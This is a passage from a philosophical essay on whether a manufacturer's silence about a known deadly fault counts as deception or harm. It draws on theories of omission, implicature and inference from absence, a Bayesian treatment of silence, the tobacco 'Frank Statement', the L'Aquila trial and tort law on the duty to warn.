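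Cicero could say all this without showing that silence is a way of doing harm. Earlier in the book, he recognises two kinds of injustice: inflicting a wrong and failing to protect people from one when one can. A defender of the doctrine of doing and allowing will want to know which kind concealment is. Cicero's definition doesn't settle this, partly because it is only about what people don't know, and a person can be unaware of a fault with or without having a false belief.

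### Eight kinds of deception

In 1977 the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed a scheme that classifies deception by its effect on beliefs, and in which silence can count as deception. James Edwin Mahon sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). Someone may acquire a false belief, keep a false belief, lose a true belief or go on lacking a true belief. The deceiver may cause any of these, which is deception by commission, or allow it, which is deception by omission. Mahon's examples of omission include not correcting a child who believes in Santa Claus, and letting a colleague believe a news report that the company's chief executive resigned for health reasons when you know he was forced out.

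The table shows how the eight kinds might look for an owner of the heater after the firm has received the test result.

| What happens to the owner | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| She acquires a false belief | The firm tells her that the valve can't leak | A newspaper wrongly calls the valve leakproof, and the firm lets her believe it |
| She keeps a false belief | She starts to doubt the heater, and the firm talks her out of it | She assumes that the heater is safe, and the firm doesn't correct her |
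| She loses a true belief | She has heard about the fault, and the firm attacks the report until she doesn't know what to think | She has heard about the fault but is forgetting it, and the firm doesn't remind her |
| She goes on lacking a true belief | The firm stops a letter that would have told her about the valve | She has never thought about the valve, and the firm tells her nothing |

How the scheme classifies the maker depends on what its customers believe. The maker let the family keep a false belief if they assumed the heater was safe, or let them remain without a true one if they had never thought about it.

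The outsider belongs in the same place, since the scheme doesn't depend on who is keeping quiet. This is a reason to be suspicious of the scheme, because few people would say that an engineer had deceived a family he never met, however badly they thought of him. Chisholm and Feehan also allow deception to be unintentional, so the outsider would have deceived the family even if he had forgotten about the report. Their list works better as an inventory of the ways people end up mistaken or ignorant than as a list of ways to wrong them.

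The reassuring maker appears twice in the scheme. Its advertisement gave buyers a false belief by commission, though by mistake. Many philosophers say that deception must be intentional and would call the advertisement only misleading. After the test, the firm knowingly lets buyers keep the false belief, which is an omission. The firm is then rather like the innocent poisoner, who learns what was in the jar while there is still time to say so.

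By silencing its employee, the maker prevents the family from acquiring a true belief. It may also cause them to keep a false one, which for Chisholm and Feehan means that they would have given up the belief if the maker had not acted. The family would have stopped trusting the heater if they had read the employee's letter, so on this account the maker deceives them by commission when it threatens her, even though it never communicated with them. By Mahon's own definition, the maker does not deceive them by making the threat, because a deceiver must bring about evidence on which the false belief rests, and the threat only keeps the family from seeing evidence that the heater is unsafe.

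### Leaving people in the dark

Mahon also reports an objection that would remove half of the table. Someone who has never heard that Tallinn is the capital of Estonia is ignorant, whereas someone who thinks the capital is Riga is mistaken. On this view, deceiving people means making them mistaken, so a person who loses a true belief, or never gets one, is left ignorant but not deceived. Mahon's example is the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, in which a company erases its clients' memories of old relationships. This makes the clients ignorant of their past but doesn't deceive them. Even Chisholm and Feehan admit that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception.

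Similarly, the philosopher Thomas Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines deception, roughly, as intentionally causing false beliefs, and treats preventing people from acquiring true beliefs as a separate concept.

If the objection is right, deception can't be all that is wrong with a maker's silence. Suppose one woman asked a friend about gas heaters before buying hers and concluded that the model was safe, while her neighbour bought the same model without thinking about safety. The firm's silence leaves the first woman with a false belief and the second with no belief. Only the first could complain of deception, yet the gas may kill them both, and it would be odd if the firm owed only the first a warning letter. Cicero's definition of concealment covers the firm's silence towards both women.

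One could reply that the neighbour does have a false belief, even if she has never put it into words. People who light a gas heater in a room full of children presumably believe it is safe, since their behaviour would otherwise be hard to explain. If acting on an assumption is enough for having a belief, the objection matters little for household products, because hardly anyone uses them without assuming they are safe. It matters more for people who don't know they are exposed to anything, such as a family living downwind of a factory, who may have no opinion about its chimney.

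### The silent tax adviser

An owner may have a false belief without the firm having deceived her, so the critic must still connect her mistake with the firm's silence. Carson tries to do this in his 2010 book *Lying and Deception*, which Mahon reviewed for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Carson thinks withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. He imagines a tax adviser who knows of a legitimate exemption that would save her client a lot of money, and says nothing. According to Carson, she intentionally causes her client to believe falsely that he can't save any more tax.

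This proposal separates the maker from the outsider, as the scheme of eight kinds doesn't. People plausibly expect a manufacturer to tell them about a deadly fault, and they expect nothing from an engineer they have never heard of. (Carson also defends a separate duty to warn customers about hazards, which doesn't depend on whether silence deceives them.)

Mahon agrees that the adviser deceives her client if she intentionally causes his false belief, but he doubts that we can infer that she intends it from the fact that she expects it. Carson accepts that people can withhold information without intending to deceive anyone, and an adviser may do so even when her client is relying on her. She might want to get home early and not care what he believes about his taxes. She would be a bad adviser, but it isn't clear that she would be deceiving him. Later in the book, Carson says that her silence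 is "tantamount to deception", but Mahon thinks this doesn't help.

Carson's example of a frightened witness seems to strengthen Mahon's reply. The witness testifies that he didn't see the defendant commit a murder, because he fears the defendant will kill him if he tells the truth. Carson holds that the witness doesn't intend to deceive the jury, and that any false belief they form is a side effect. A heater firm might similarly say in its defence that it kept quiet to avoid the expense of a recall, and that its customers' misplaced trust was a side effect.

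The defence works less well for the firm. The witness's testimony can protect him even if the jury doesn't believe it, but the firm saves money only until the owners find out. It therefore needs them to remain ignorant, but not to believe anything false. Owners who had vague doubts about their heaters, but no evidence, might suit it nearly as well as contented ones. Such a firm intends to keep people in the dark, which Mahon doesn't count as deceiving them.

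A firm that earns a commission on every bottle of gas has a harder time defending itself. It profits only if people keep lighting their heaters, and few would do so unless they thought the heaters were safe. If it stays silent to keep earning the commission, it wants them to keep believing something it knows is false. The same is true of a firm that hopes its good reputation will help it sell them a cooker next year. Whether a silent maker intends to deceive its customers may therefore depend on how it makes its money.

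Carson's condition raises another difficulty if we use it to explain why the maker should warn anybody. If silence deceives the owners only because the maker had an obligation to tell them, we can't explain that obligation by saying that silence deceives. The argument has to start from something else, such as a promise or what the owners are in fact counting on.

### How silence can communicate

The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "conversational implicature" for what speakers convey without saying it, which listeners work out by assuming that they are being cooperative. *Omissive Implicature* (Swanson 2016) extends the idea to what people leave unsaid. If everyone expects an apology and none comes, the omission conveys that the person lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to apologise.

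Suppose the owners expect the maker to tell them about any deadly fault, and the maker knows this. On Swanson's account, its silence conveys that it lacks sufficient reason to send a warning. The owners will probably conclude that there is no fault. But Swanson points out that an omission doesn't show why the reason was missing, and the firm's directors might sincerely think that the cost of a recall outweighed the case for a warning. The silence would then convey what the directors believe, and the falsehood would lie only in the owners' further inference that there is no fault. A firm that counts on its customers to make that inference is not much better than one that misleads them outright.

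Swanson argues that if someone has been coerced into silence, we should infer only that they lacked sufficient reason to speak. Anyone who knew about the threat to the heater firm's employee wouldn't be reassured that she had never complained about the valve. The owners don't know about the threat, so they may well take her silence as a good sign.

A message can also build up over a long series of statements. Swanson's example is the work of great philosophers who wrote at length about rights and personhood but hardly touched on slavery or colonial conquest. No single book had to cover these subjects, but leaving them out of all the books conveyed that they weren't very important. If the heater firm sent its customers a newsletter every autumn with advice on cleaning the grille and saving gas, a single issue that didn't mention the valve would mean little. But after several years of such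 issues, a reader could fairly assume that the firm had nothing worse to report.

People can convey something false by staying silent, even if none of them intends to. In another of Swanson's examples, a waiter asks a table of diners whether they need anything. Each would like hot sauce, but nobody wants to send the waiter off for one person's sake. After a while they all take it that nobody wants any. Several engineers who had seen the same test result could mislead one another in the same way if each took the others' silence to mean that the fault wasn't serious.

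The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has proposed a general rule that when someone makes a claim in a cooperative conversation and a listener visibly says nothing, others may presume that the listener doesn't reject it. The presumption fails if, for example, objecting would be improper or burdensome. So if an owner at a public meeting said that the heaters were perfectly safe, and the firm's representative said nothing, the audience could presume that he had no objection. If the outsider overheard the same remark on a bus, nobody could presume anything from his silence, because he was not part of the conversation.

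In *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, Klieber (2024) argues that the rule is too simple. A woman tells her father that she is getting married, and he looks at her for an uncomfortably long time without speaking. He was free to object, but she doesn't take him to have agreed. For Klieber, silence may convey agreement, disagreement or nothing much, and we can tell which only from the context. The silence of the firm's representative might likewise alarm everyone present. This makes it harder to say what a manufacturer's silence means in general, particularly if the manufacturer hasn't been in touch with its customers for two years and so isn't in a conversation with them.

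Sometimes the parties have agreed in advance what silence will mean. Suppose the heater came with a registration card saying that the firm would write to registered owners if it ever found a fault, and that no letter would mean no fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a person can lie by staying silent if the silence is an agreed signal that replaces a statement. It mentions a Californian case from 1987 in which a prospective juror didn't speak or raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated this as answering no and found him guilty of perjury. Fallis (2018), in *Lying and omissions*, likewise holds that not speaking may be lying where we can construe it as a communication. If the firm had sent its customers the card and then filed the test result without writing to them, it would be telling them something false.

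Without such an agreement, "lie" is probably the wrong word. In the experiments reported in *Lying by Omission*, almost nobody counted an omission as a lie once they could answer more flexibly. They may still not have thought the omissions were innocent, since there are many ways to deceive people without lying. Kant's example was a man who packs a bag, as if going on holiday, to catch a thief.

### Half-truths

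A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with glandular fever for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before.

Suppose a customer rings the heater firm after the test and asks whether her model is safe. The firm replies that every heater passed all the required checks before it left the factory. That is also true, but it is misleading because it omits the later test. By answering, the firm has given her a reason to trust the heater that she would not have had if nobody had picked up the phone. So this is deception by commission, even on Mahon's definition. The answer's message does rest partly on a silence, and Colonna Dahlman (2021) argues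 in *The non-saying of what should have been said* that the same is true of many implicatures.

Many people feel that half-truths are more respectable than lies. Lycan, in *The morality of deception*, finds no good argument that lying is, other things being equal, morally worse than deceiving someone by implication. But he sees a large and principled gap between misleading people and merely not revealing something, though he accepts that silence can deceive in some contexts and can be wrong in others. (The law on selling shares relies on a similar distinction between half-truths and pure silence.)

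Every statement leaves something out, so not every omission can make a statement a half-truth. A brochure that lists the heater's colours isn't misleading about the valve, because nobody would look there for news of a fault. But the customer's question made the test relevant, and so would a visit from a fitter who looked over the heater and said he was satisfied. In the earlier example of suppression, the firm let its employee write to the buyers but replaced her paragraph on carbon monoxide with advice about servicing. That letter would also be a half-truth, and in one respect worse than no letter, because a family that read it might think they knew all they needed to know.

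A firm can avoid telling half-truths by saying nothing. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend silence, which may leave customers no safer. The prohibition on half-truths also can't by itself require the firm to send a warning, because it only limits what the firm may say if it speaks.

### Whether the silence only allows a false belief

A firm whose silence deceives its customers breaks a duty that most people would call negative, since one can normally avoid deceiving people without helping anybody. It breaks that duty to the family and to the thousands of owners whose valves never leaked.

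How much this adds to the case against the firm depends on why deceiving people is wrong. In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mahon observes that Carson argues only for a presumption against harmful lying and deception, which seems to derive from a more basic presumption against causing or intending harm. If deceiving the family is wrong only because it harms them, we still have to ask whether the firm's silence harmed them. The duty not to deceive is independent of the duty not to harm only if deception is wrong for some other reason, for example because it abuses people's trust. Even then, the duty might not be especially strict, since most people think it right to lie to the Gestapo about where a Jew is hiding.

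Chisholm and Feehan's wording raises a more basic problem, because they say that someone who deceives by omission *allows* another person to acquire or keep a false belief. If allowing people to be poisoned is easier to justify than poisoning them, then allowing them to be mistaken is presumably easier to justify than causing their mistake. A duty to correct other people's mistakes looks like a duty to help them. The argument that silence is only a failure to help would then apply to the false belief as it did to the carbon monoxide.

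Most theories of doing and allowing support this objection when the silence is unremarkable. If everyone at the firm had slept through the winter, the family would still have trusted their heater, so on Donagan's test the firm merely allowed them to. Bennett would agree, because nearly everything else the firm might have done would also have left the family believing the heater was safe. For Foot, the firm did more than allow this belief only if it started or sustained the sequence of events that led to it. But the family may have trusted the heater because gas appliances are usually safe, or because their neighbours had one, and the firm's silence contributed to neither.

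The registration card makes a difference, because an owner who asked herself why she trusted the heater could answer that the firm had promised to write about any fault and hadn't written. The silence is now her evidence, and it contributes to her belief much as a false statement would. Donagan's test still implies that the firm merely allows her mistake, but it also implied that Franz merely allowed a man to be tortured to death. Woollard's account fits better, because it counts a missing letter as part of the sequence if people take it for granted that a letter would have come. Even Mahon's demand for evidence seems to be met if the firm keeps quiet so that she will conclude that the heater has no fault.

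This suggests that a maker's silence can do more than allow a false belief when the owner trusts the heater partly because she has heard nothing from the maker. Nobody takes a stranger's silence as a sign that their heater is safe, so the outsider who says nothing only leaves the family as mistaken as they were. It is an empirical question how often people take silence as a sign of safety when it comes from ordinary manufacturers, who have sent them no such card.

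However, people can't turn just any silence into deception by drawing conclusions from it. We can avoid lying by not speaking, but we can't avoid being silent about most of what we know. If the families in one street began to treat the engineer's silence as proof that their appliances were safe, he wouldn't be deceiving them unless he accepted the role of warning them, or at least took advantage of it. A manufacturer that advertises a safety helpline, or issues warnings about its other products, has gone some way towards accepting that role. One that sold its heaters without saying what it would do after the sale can more plausibly claim that it only failed to correct its customers' own mistake, though they might answer that anyone who sells gas appliances has already accepted the role.

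## How silence keeps up false confidence

An owner who takes the maker's silence as a sign that her heater is safe may leave it burning overnight or decide against a carbon monoxide alarm. If she is then poisoned, the silence helped to cause the poisoning as well as her mistake, whether or not it also deceived her. This is true only if she concluded from the silence that the heater was safe and acted differently as a result.

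### "I would have heard about it by now"

Sanford Goldberg, who proposed the rule about silent listeners, has also studied what people conclude from an absence of news. In an opinion piece for the Illinois Times, he describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply around the world, because he thought he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the news had given it little coverage. Goldberg thinks this reasoning is sometimes sound. For example, if you haven't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, it probably hasn't.

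*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* sets out his account with the example of Victoria, an office worker in Manhattan. She overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States, and she dismisses the claim because the newspapers would have reported it. For Goldberg, she knows that there is no war if her belief isn't true merely by luck and five conditions hold:

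- Some person or organisation tends to report on such matters.
- It reliably finds out about them and publishes what it finds.
- It has had enough time to do so.
- Victoria hasn't come across any report of a war.
- She would have come across a report if there had been one.

The owner of a heater knows only that she hasn't come across a warning. The maker is an obvious source of one, since it knows the product and may have her address, but she doesn't know whether it still tests a model it no longer makes. Hearing nothing in the week after a test tells her little, because letters take time to write and post. If she bought the heater second-hand, even an honest firm might not know where to find her.

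Her belief can still be reasonable even if it is wrong. Goldberg holds that a belief of this kind is justified, even if it falls short of knowledge, when the person is properly sensitive to the social conditions that make the five conditions likely to hold. If manufacturers nearly always report deadly faults, and she trusts them for that reason, she may be justified in trusting the one that doesn't.

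When a source covers a subject well enough, the absence of news can be very good evidence that nothing has happened. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) argue in *The epistemology of absence-based inference* that in such cases, lacking good evidence for a claim amounts to having good evidence against it. This contradicts the slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence, but only for people with a source that would have reported the news.

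People can easily be wrong about having such a source. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* imagines Jim, a white industrial worker in 1980s Detroit, who hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason. He rejects the claim because he thinks he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press* if it were true. The claim is true, but racial injustice has kept the news from reaching him. Jim reasons as Victoria does, and Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, points out that people who rely on coverage they don't have may be unable to tell that they lack it.

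Levy also limits the inference to news that would be widely reported. He couldn't dismiss a video that gave a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini just because he had heard nothing about it, since few newspapers would report such a change. Likewise, a worn valve in one discontinued heater might never make the national news. The family's inference is more reasonable if it rests on the silence of the maker, which could write to them directly, than on the silence of the press.

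### How much silence should lower the estimate

A simple calculation shows how much hearing no warning should change the public's estimate of a danger. Suppose the public thinks there is a 10% chance that a heater has a dangerous fault, and assumes that firms never issue false alarms. If a thousand firms each make one model of heater, a hundred models are dangerous and nine hundred are safe.

If people think that firms warn of a real hazard 90% of the time, they expect ninety of the hundred firms with dangerous heaters to issue a warning and ten to say nothing. The nine hundred firms with safe heaters also say nothing, so ten of the 910 silent firms have a dangerous heater. An owner who has heard nothing should therefore put the chance that their heater is dangerous at about 1.1%.

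If people expect only 20% of dangerous firms to warn them, they expect 80 of the 100 dangerous firms to stay silent, along with the 900 safe ones. Silence then lowers their estimate of the chance of a hazard only from 10% to 80 out of 980, or about 8.2%. In general, if *h* is the initial chance of a hazard and *w* is the expected chance of a warning when a hazard exists, the estimate after silence is *h*(1 − *w*) / (1 − *hw*).

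Now suppose the firm never warns anyone. It would have stayed silent whether or not its heater was dangerous, so its silence is no evidence either way, and the chance of a hazard is still 10%.

| Expected chance of a warning if there is a hazard | Estimate after silence | How far the estimate falls short if the firm never warns |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 8.9 percentage points |
| 50% | 5.3% | 4.7 percentage points |
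| 20% | 8.2% | 1.8 percentage points |
| 0% | 10% | None |

Silence misleads people roughly in proportion to the candour they expect. A firm with an excellent reputation can mislead nearly all its customers by saying nothing, while one that everyone knows to be secretive misleads almost nobody. Even a firm with no reputation of its own can mislead customers this way if most other firms are honest. If nine manufacturers out of ten are honest and customers can't tell which is the tenth, they will trust its silence as much as the others'.

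Awkwardly, this seems to imply that a firm could reduce its share of the blame by becoming notorious for hiding faults. But it would escape only the charge of creating false confidence. It would still have made a heater that endangered its customers and kept quiet about the fault.

The expected chance of a warning combines the chance that the firm will find the fault with the chance that it will then tell people. An owner who expects a warning 20% of the time may think that the firm is honest but rarely tests old heaters, or that it tests them thoroughly but usually hides the results. Suppose she learns that the firm has run a test that would have revealed any fault. If she thinks the firm is honest, its silence should convince her that the heater is safe. If she thinks it hides most faults, she should still put the chance of a fault at 8.2%.

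Even a large error about the risk may not change what someone does. Suppose an owner would buy a carbon monoxide alarm if she thought the chance of a fault was above 5%. If she believes there is a 90% chance she would be warned of a fault, hearing nothing leads her not to buy one. If she believes that chance is only 20%, she buys it anyway. Her more anxious neighbour, who would buy an alarm at 1%, does so in either case, while a careless one who would buy it only at 15% goes without.

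The outsider's silence can add slightly to the public's confidence, even though nobody expects to hear from him or relies on him in particular. People may think that if the heater were dangerous, somebody would have said so. Suppose that twenty engineers would learn of any fault, and that each would have a 10% chance of speaking up, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would speak is about 88%, so when all twenty are silent, the estimated chance of a fault falls to about 1.3%. Leaving out any one engineer would raise that estimate by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

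The maker silences engineers with a threat, but its customers don't know about the threat and still expect engineers to speak up. Like Jim, they rely on coverage that has stopped working.

### Whether people are suspicious enough

Economists have a well-known argument that when a firm could easily prove its product is good, customers should treat silence as bad news, since they can ask why the firm hasn't proved it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this argument in a laboratory game with two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the receiver or leave the message blank, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess.

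In theory, almost every sender should reveal the number. If all of them left the message blank, the average would be 3, so senders with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing theirs. A blank message would then mean a 1, a 2 or a 3, with an average of 2, so senders with a 3 would show theirs too. Only senders with a 1 or a 2 would still leave the message blank, with an average of 1.5, so those with a 2 would also reveal their number. Only senders with a 1 would have no reason to show it, and receivers should treat every blank message as a 1.

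The players behaved differently. Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to guess, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of a blank message unless they got repeated feedback about their guesses.

The receivers' mistake is worrying because they had good reason to be suspicious. They knew that the sender had seen a number and wanted them to guess high, whereas the heater's owners don't know that anybody has tested it. In the model in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), silence is more likely to reflect concealment when the sender is more likely to have information, if the sender's standard for what to reveal stays the same. The owners therefore have less reason to suspect the firm than the receivers had to suspect a blank message. They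 also get little useful feedback. Someone who plays the game many times can learn what a blank message usually means, but a family may learn what a manufacturer's silence meant only once, too late to avoid the harm.

Still, a receiver who isn't suspicious enough may not find silence reassuring. Someone who guesses 2 after a blank message, when the right guess is 1, has become more pessimistic, but not by enough. Silence is also less suspicious in the heater case than in the game. A sender with a 5 has good reason to show it, whereas nobody expects a manufacturer to write each winter to say that the valve is still fine. If owners started asking for the latest test results, the firm's silence would begin to look like a blank message.

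Experiments with labels on media come closer to testing whether people find silence reassuring. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) cites large experiments in several countries in which disclosures made people more vigilant in general and did not lead them to assume that everything without a disclosure was accurate. The paper responds to the objection that its proposal would make people trust items without a warning. It argues that this effect is unlikely, though it did not test it.

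If safety warnings work the same way, a letter about a faulty cooker might make people more careful with their heaters too. But if the same firm made the heater, the letter also shows that the firm writes to customers when it finds a fault, which the label on a stranger's video doesn't show. The letter could therefore make owners both warier of gas appliances and more trusting of that firm's silence. There is some evidence that people judge silence too leniently, but less that they commonly treat it as proof of safety.

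### The belief that was there already

A defender of the firm can accept all the arithmetic but reply that the family would have trusted the heater anyway. It had kept them warm for two winters, and nobody they knew had been poisoned. On this view, the silence left an existing belief in place, just as a man who doesn't stop a boulder leaves it rolling. Goldberg's opinion piece gives this view some support by warning that people who rely on an absence of news in badly covered areas will "persist in whatever beliefs" they already have.

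For many owners this is probably right. Some never think about what the maker would do, and others would light the heater even if they thought there was a 10% chance of a fault. The firm still fails to warn them, but the false confidence that puts them at risk has nothing to do with its silence.

The objection doesn't apply to an owner who keeps updating her beliefs. Suppose she starts with a 10% estimate that her heater is faulty, and thinks that if it is, the firm has a 50% chance each year of finding the fault and warning her. After one silent year her estimate should be about 5.3%, after two years about 2.7%, and after three years about 1.4%. Her belief hasn't stayed as it was, because she trusts the heater more each year that she hears nothing.

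The firm's silence can also lead the owner to dismiss her doubts. Suppose she wakes with a headache one morning and wonders about the heater. Then she remembers that the firm has never written to her, and she blames the wine. Victoria likewise used the absence of news to dismiss something that might otherwise have worried her. Without that reassurance, the owner might have rung a fitter, which could have saved her.

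She might have had two good reasons to trust the heater, the maker's silence and a friend who owned the same model, either of which would have been enough. Sassan killed Victor even though Baxter would have shot him otherwise, so a cause can be part of a harmful process without making a difference to the outcome. Similarly, the silence may be part of what kept her lighting the heater, provided that she actually relied on it. If she could have relied on it but didn't, the silence was only a backup, like Baxter waiting across the street.

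As with deception, the firm isn't responsible for her conclusions merely because she drew them. A critic still has to explain why she expected the firm to speak.

### When the maker created the expectation

Without the firm's reassuring advertisement, the family would have turned the heater off at bedtime. The firm therefore can't say that the family would have trusted the heater anyway, because its own advertisement caused that trust. That would be like a poisoner saying that the tea was already poisonous when she decided not to mention it.

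A firm can build confidence in its product or in its own candour. An advertisement that calls the heater safe makes people think a fault less likely from the start. If the firm promises to test every model for as long as anyone owns one, and to report what it finds, people expect to be warned of any fault. In the calculation above, a promise that raised the expected chance of a warning from 20% to 90% would lower people's estimate of the chance of a fault, when they have heard no warning, from 8.2% to 1.1%. If nobody ever sends the warnings, that drop comes entirely from the firm's promise.

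Silence plays a larger part after a promise of candour than after a claim that the heater is safe. A family that trusts the heater because the advertisement called it safe may never think about what the maker has or hasn't said since, so the firm lets itself do harm only by leaving the old statement uncorrected. After a promise to write, like the one on the registration card, the firm is also supplying part of what keeps them lighting the heater, which comes close to what Foot meant by sustaining a harmful sequence. (Courts have faced a similar question about a lighthouse that went dark after sailors had learned to rely on it.)

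The defender can reply that in both cases the firm's only positive act was an innocent statement made years ago. This is true, but if the family's confidence is part of the process that killed them, the firm started that part. The remaining dispute is about how much an innocent start should count, as in the innocent poisoner's case. But the firm is easier to single out here, because the delivery driver never told the family they could sleep beside the heater.

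The size of the firm's responsibility should depend on how much its statement still influences the people who heard it. An advertisement that an owner glanced at once and forgot has little to do with why she lights the heater tonight, but instructions she keeps in a kitchen drawer may have a great deal to do with it. A firm can usually learn about this influence only in general terms, by asking a sample of customers what they remember, but it can hardly claim not to know the purpose of its own advertising.

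### The Frank Statement

In January 1954, after widely publicized experiments on mice had linked smoking to cancer, American tobacco companies published an advertisement headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". According to *TIRC Announced*, a page from an archive of the industry's documents, fourteen companies and trade associations sponsored the advertisement, ran it in more than 400 newspapers, and aimed to reach about 43 million people.

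In the text, which PBS reproduces, the companies said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that eminent doctors had questioned the significance of the experiments. They wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." They also accepted an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility, "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to support research.

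So the advertisement built both kinds of confidence. It made cigarettes seem less dangerous, and it gave smokers a reason to think the companies would speak up if their research found serious harm. Five years later, a smoker who believed it could reasonably have taken the lack of bad news from the companies as a sign that they had found nothing serious. Without the promise, the same lack of news would have been much weaker evidence.

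It is harder to say how much damage the companies did in this way. They kept disputing the evidence in public after 1954, and in 2006 a federal judge found that they had defrauded the public about the dangers of smoking for decades. The effect of what they left out is therefore hard to separate from the effect of what they said. Smokers also had other sources, including the Surgeon General's 1964 report, which concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. And an advertisement aimed at 43 million people may have convinced far fewer.

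The heater maker that reassured its customers is also more innocent than the tobacco companies, because it had no reason to doubt its advertisement when it printed it. The tobacco companies published theirs to answer evidence of danger that had already appeared, so they can't say they learned of the problem only after their customers had begun to trust them.

### L'Aquila

Small tremors had shaken the Italian town of L'Aquila for months when an official panel of experts, the Major Risks Commission, met there on 31 March 2009. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors charged six scientists and engineers with manslaughter, along with Bernardo De Bernardinis, then deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department. Eos reported that the charges covered 29 of the deaths, and that prosecutors accused the seven of assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring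 the town.

The charge of false reassurance depended on a causal claim. According to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*, the prosecutors argued that De Bernardinis's statements had convinced residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake, when they would have been safer outside. If that was right, his words had changed what frightened people believed, and they stayed in bed when they would otherwise have gone outside.

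In October 2012 the trial court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. According to Physics World, the judge, Marco Billi, blamed the defendants for their "conscious and uncritical" participation in a "media operation" ordered by the head of the department. On this view, experts who let officials use them to calm the public share responsibility for the result, even if they do little of the reassuring themselves.

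In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six experts. It also reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years and suspended it, Mackinnon (2014) reported. A year later Italy's highest court rejected all the appeals against the six acquittals, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a statement from INGV, the country's geophysics institute. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015) confirms that the court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction. The courts concluded that the scientists had said only that the chance of a major earthquake was unchanged, while De Bernardinis had wrongly told the public not to worry.

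Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reported that the appeal court acquitted even De Bernardinis over sixteen of the deaths and convicted him over thirteen. The judges had not yet published their reasons, but the split would make sense if they had considered each victim separately, since a reassurance can only have caused the deaths of people who heard it and changed their plans because of it. Similarly, even if an advertisement for the heater was seriously misleading, some of the people who died may never have seen it.

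Leaving someone else's false reassurance uncorrected may still be wrong despite the acquittals, because criminal courts need proof of a crime, and a person can do something badly wrong without committing one. The scientists also didn't make the hazard or hide a result showing that an earthquake was coming, since nobody had one. De Bernardinis didn't make the hazard either, but he did encourage the false confidence. The reassuring maker made the hazard, encouraged false confidence about it, and then received a test result that proved its reassurance false.

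## How the law treats failure to warn

The Italian courts acquitted the experts and punished the official who had reassured L'Aquila. Courts elsewhere have also had to decide when keeping quiet about a danger is a legal wrong. Many of their decisions belong to tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. American tort lawyers make a distinction like the one between doing and allowing harm. They call creating a risk "misfeasance", which usually brings a duty to take care, and failing to protect someone from a risk one did not create "nonfeasance", which usually doesn't.

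### The stranger and the water company

Abraham and Kendrick (2019), in *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, illustrate the rule with a pedestrian who steps in front of a car. The driver must take reasonable care to stop, but a bystander who sees what is about to happen has no legal duty to act, presumably not even to shout a warning. They also quote a well-known treatise's example of an expert swimmer with a boat and a rope, who may sit on the dock smoking while a man drowns in front of him. Under this rule, the outsider owes the family no legal duty, even though he could have saved them by sending a letter.

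The law requires some people to protect strangers. In the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who finds that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, even if the therapist has never met them. The duty comes from the therapist's relationship with the patient, whereas an outsider who learns of a technological hazard has no comparable tie to the firm responsible or the family at risk.

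American judges still quote a formula from *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928). A waterworks company had agreed with the city of Rensselaer, New York, to supply water to its fire hydrants. When a building caught fire, the company allegedly was told promptly but didn't provide enough pressure, and the fire spread to a warehouse and destroyed it. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the New York Court of Appeals, rejected the warehouse owner's claim. He asked whether a defendant has "launched a force or instrument of harm", or whether his inaction is "at most a refusal to become an instrument for good".

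This is close to Foot's contrast between starting a harmful sequence and forbearing to prevent one. McMahan's criteria seem to lead to the same verdict, since the company withheld protection that it would have provided itself and that had not yet reached the fire. But the company was more than a bystander, because it had promised the city the water at $42.50 a year for each hydrant. Cardozo also worried that a company liable to everyone would have to pay even if the whole city burned down. That is a good reason not to make a water company insure a city, but it doesn't affect whether the company harmed the warehouse owner or only failed to help him.

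The same court applied the formula to a snow-clearing firm in *Espinal v. Melville Snow Contractors, Inc.* (2002). A woman had slipped on ice in a car park that the firm had contracted to plough. The court held that the firm owed her no duty, because it had cleared the snow as agreed and had not made the ice worse. A contractor can owe a duty to outsiders if it launches something harmful, if they rely on its continued work, or if it takes over an owner's whole responsibility for keeping a place safe. The court added that making an existing danger worse counts as launching one. A fitter who serviced the heater and left the valve looser than he found it could therefore be liable even if he had no part in making the heater.

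### Dangers created innocently

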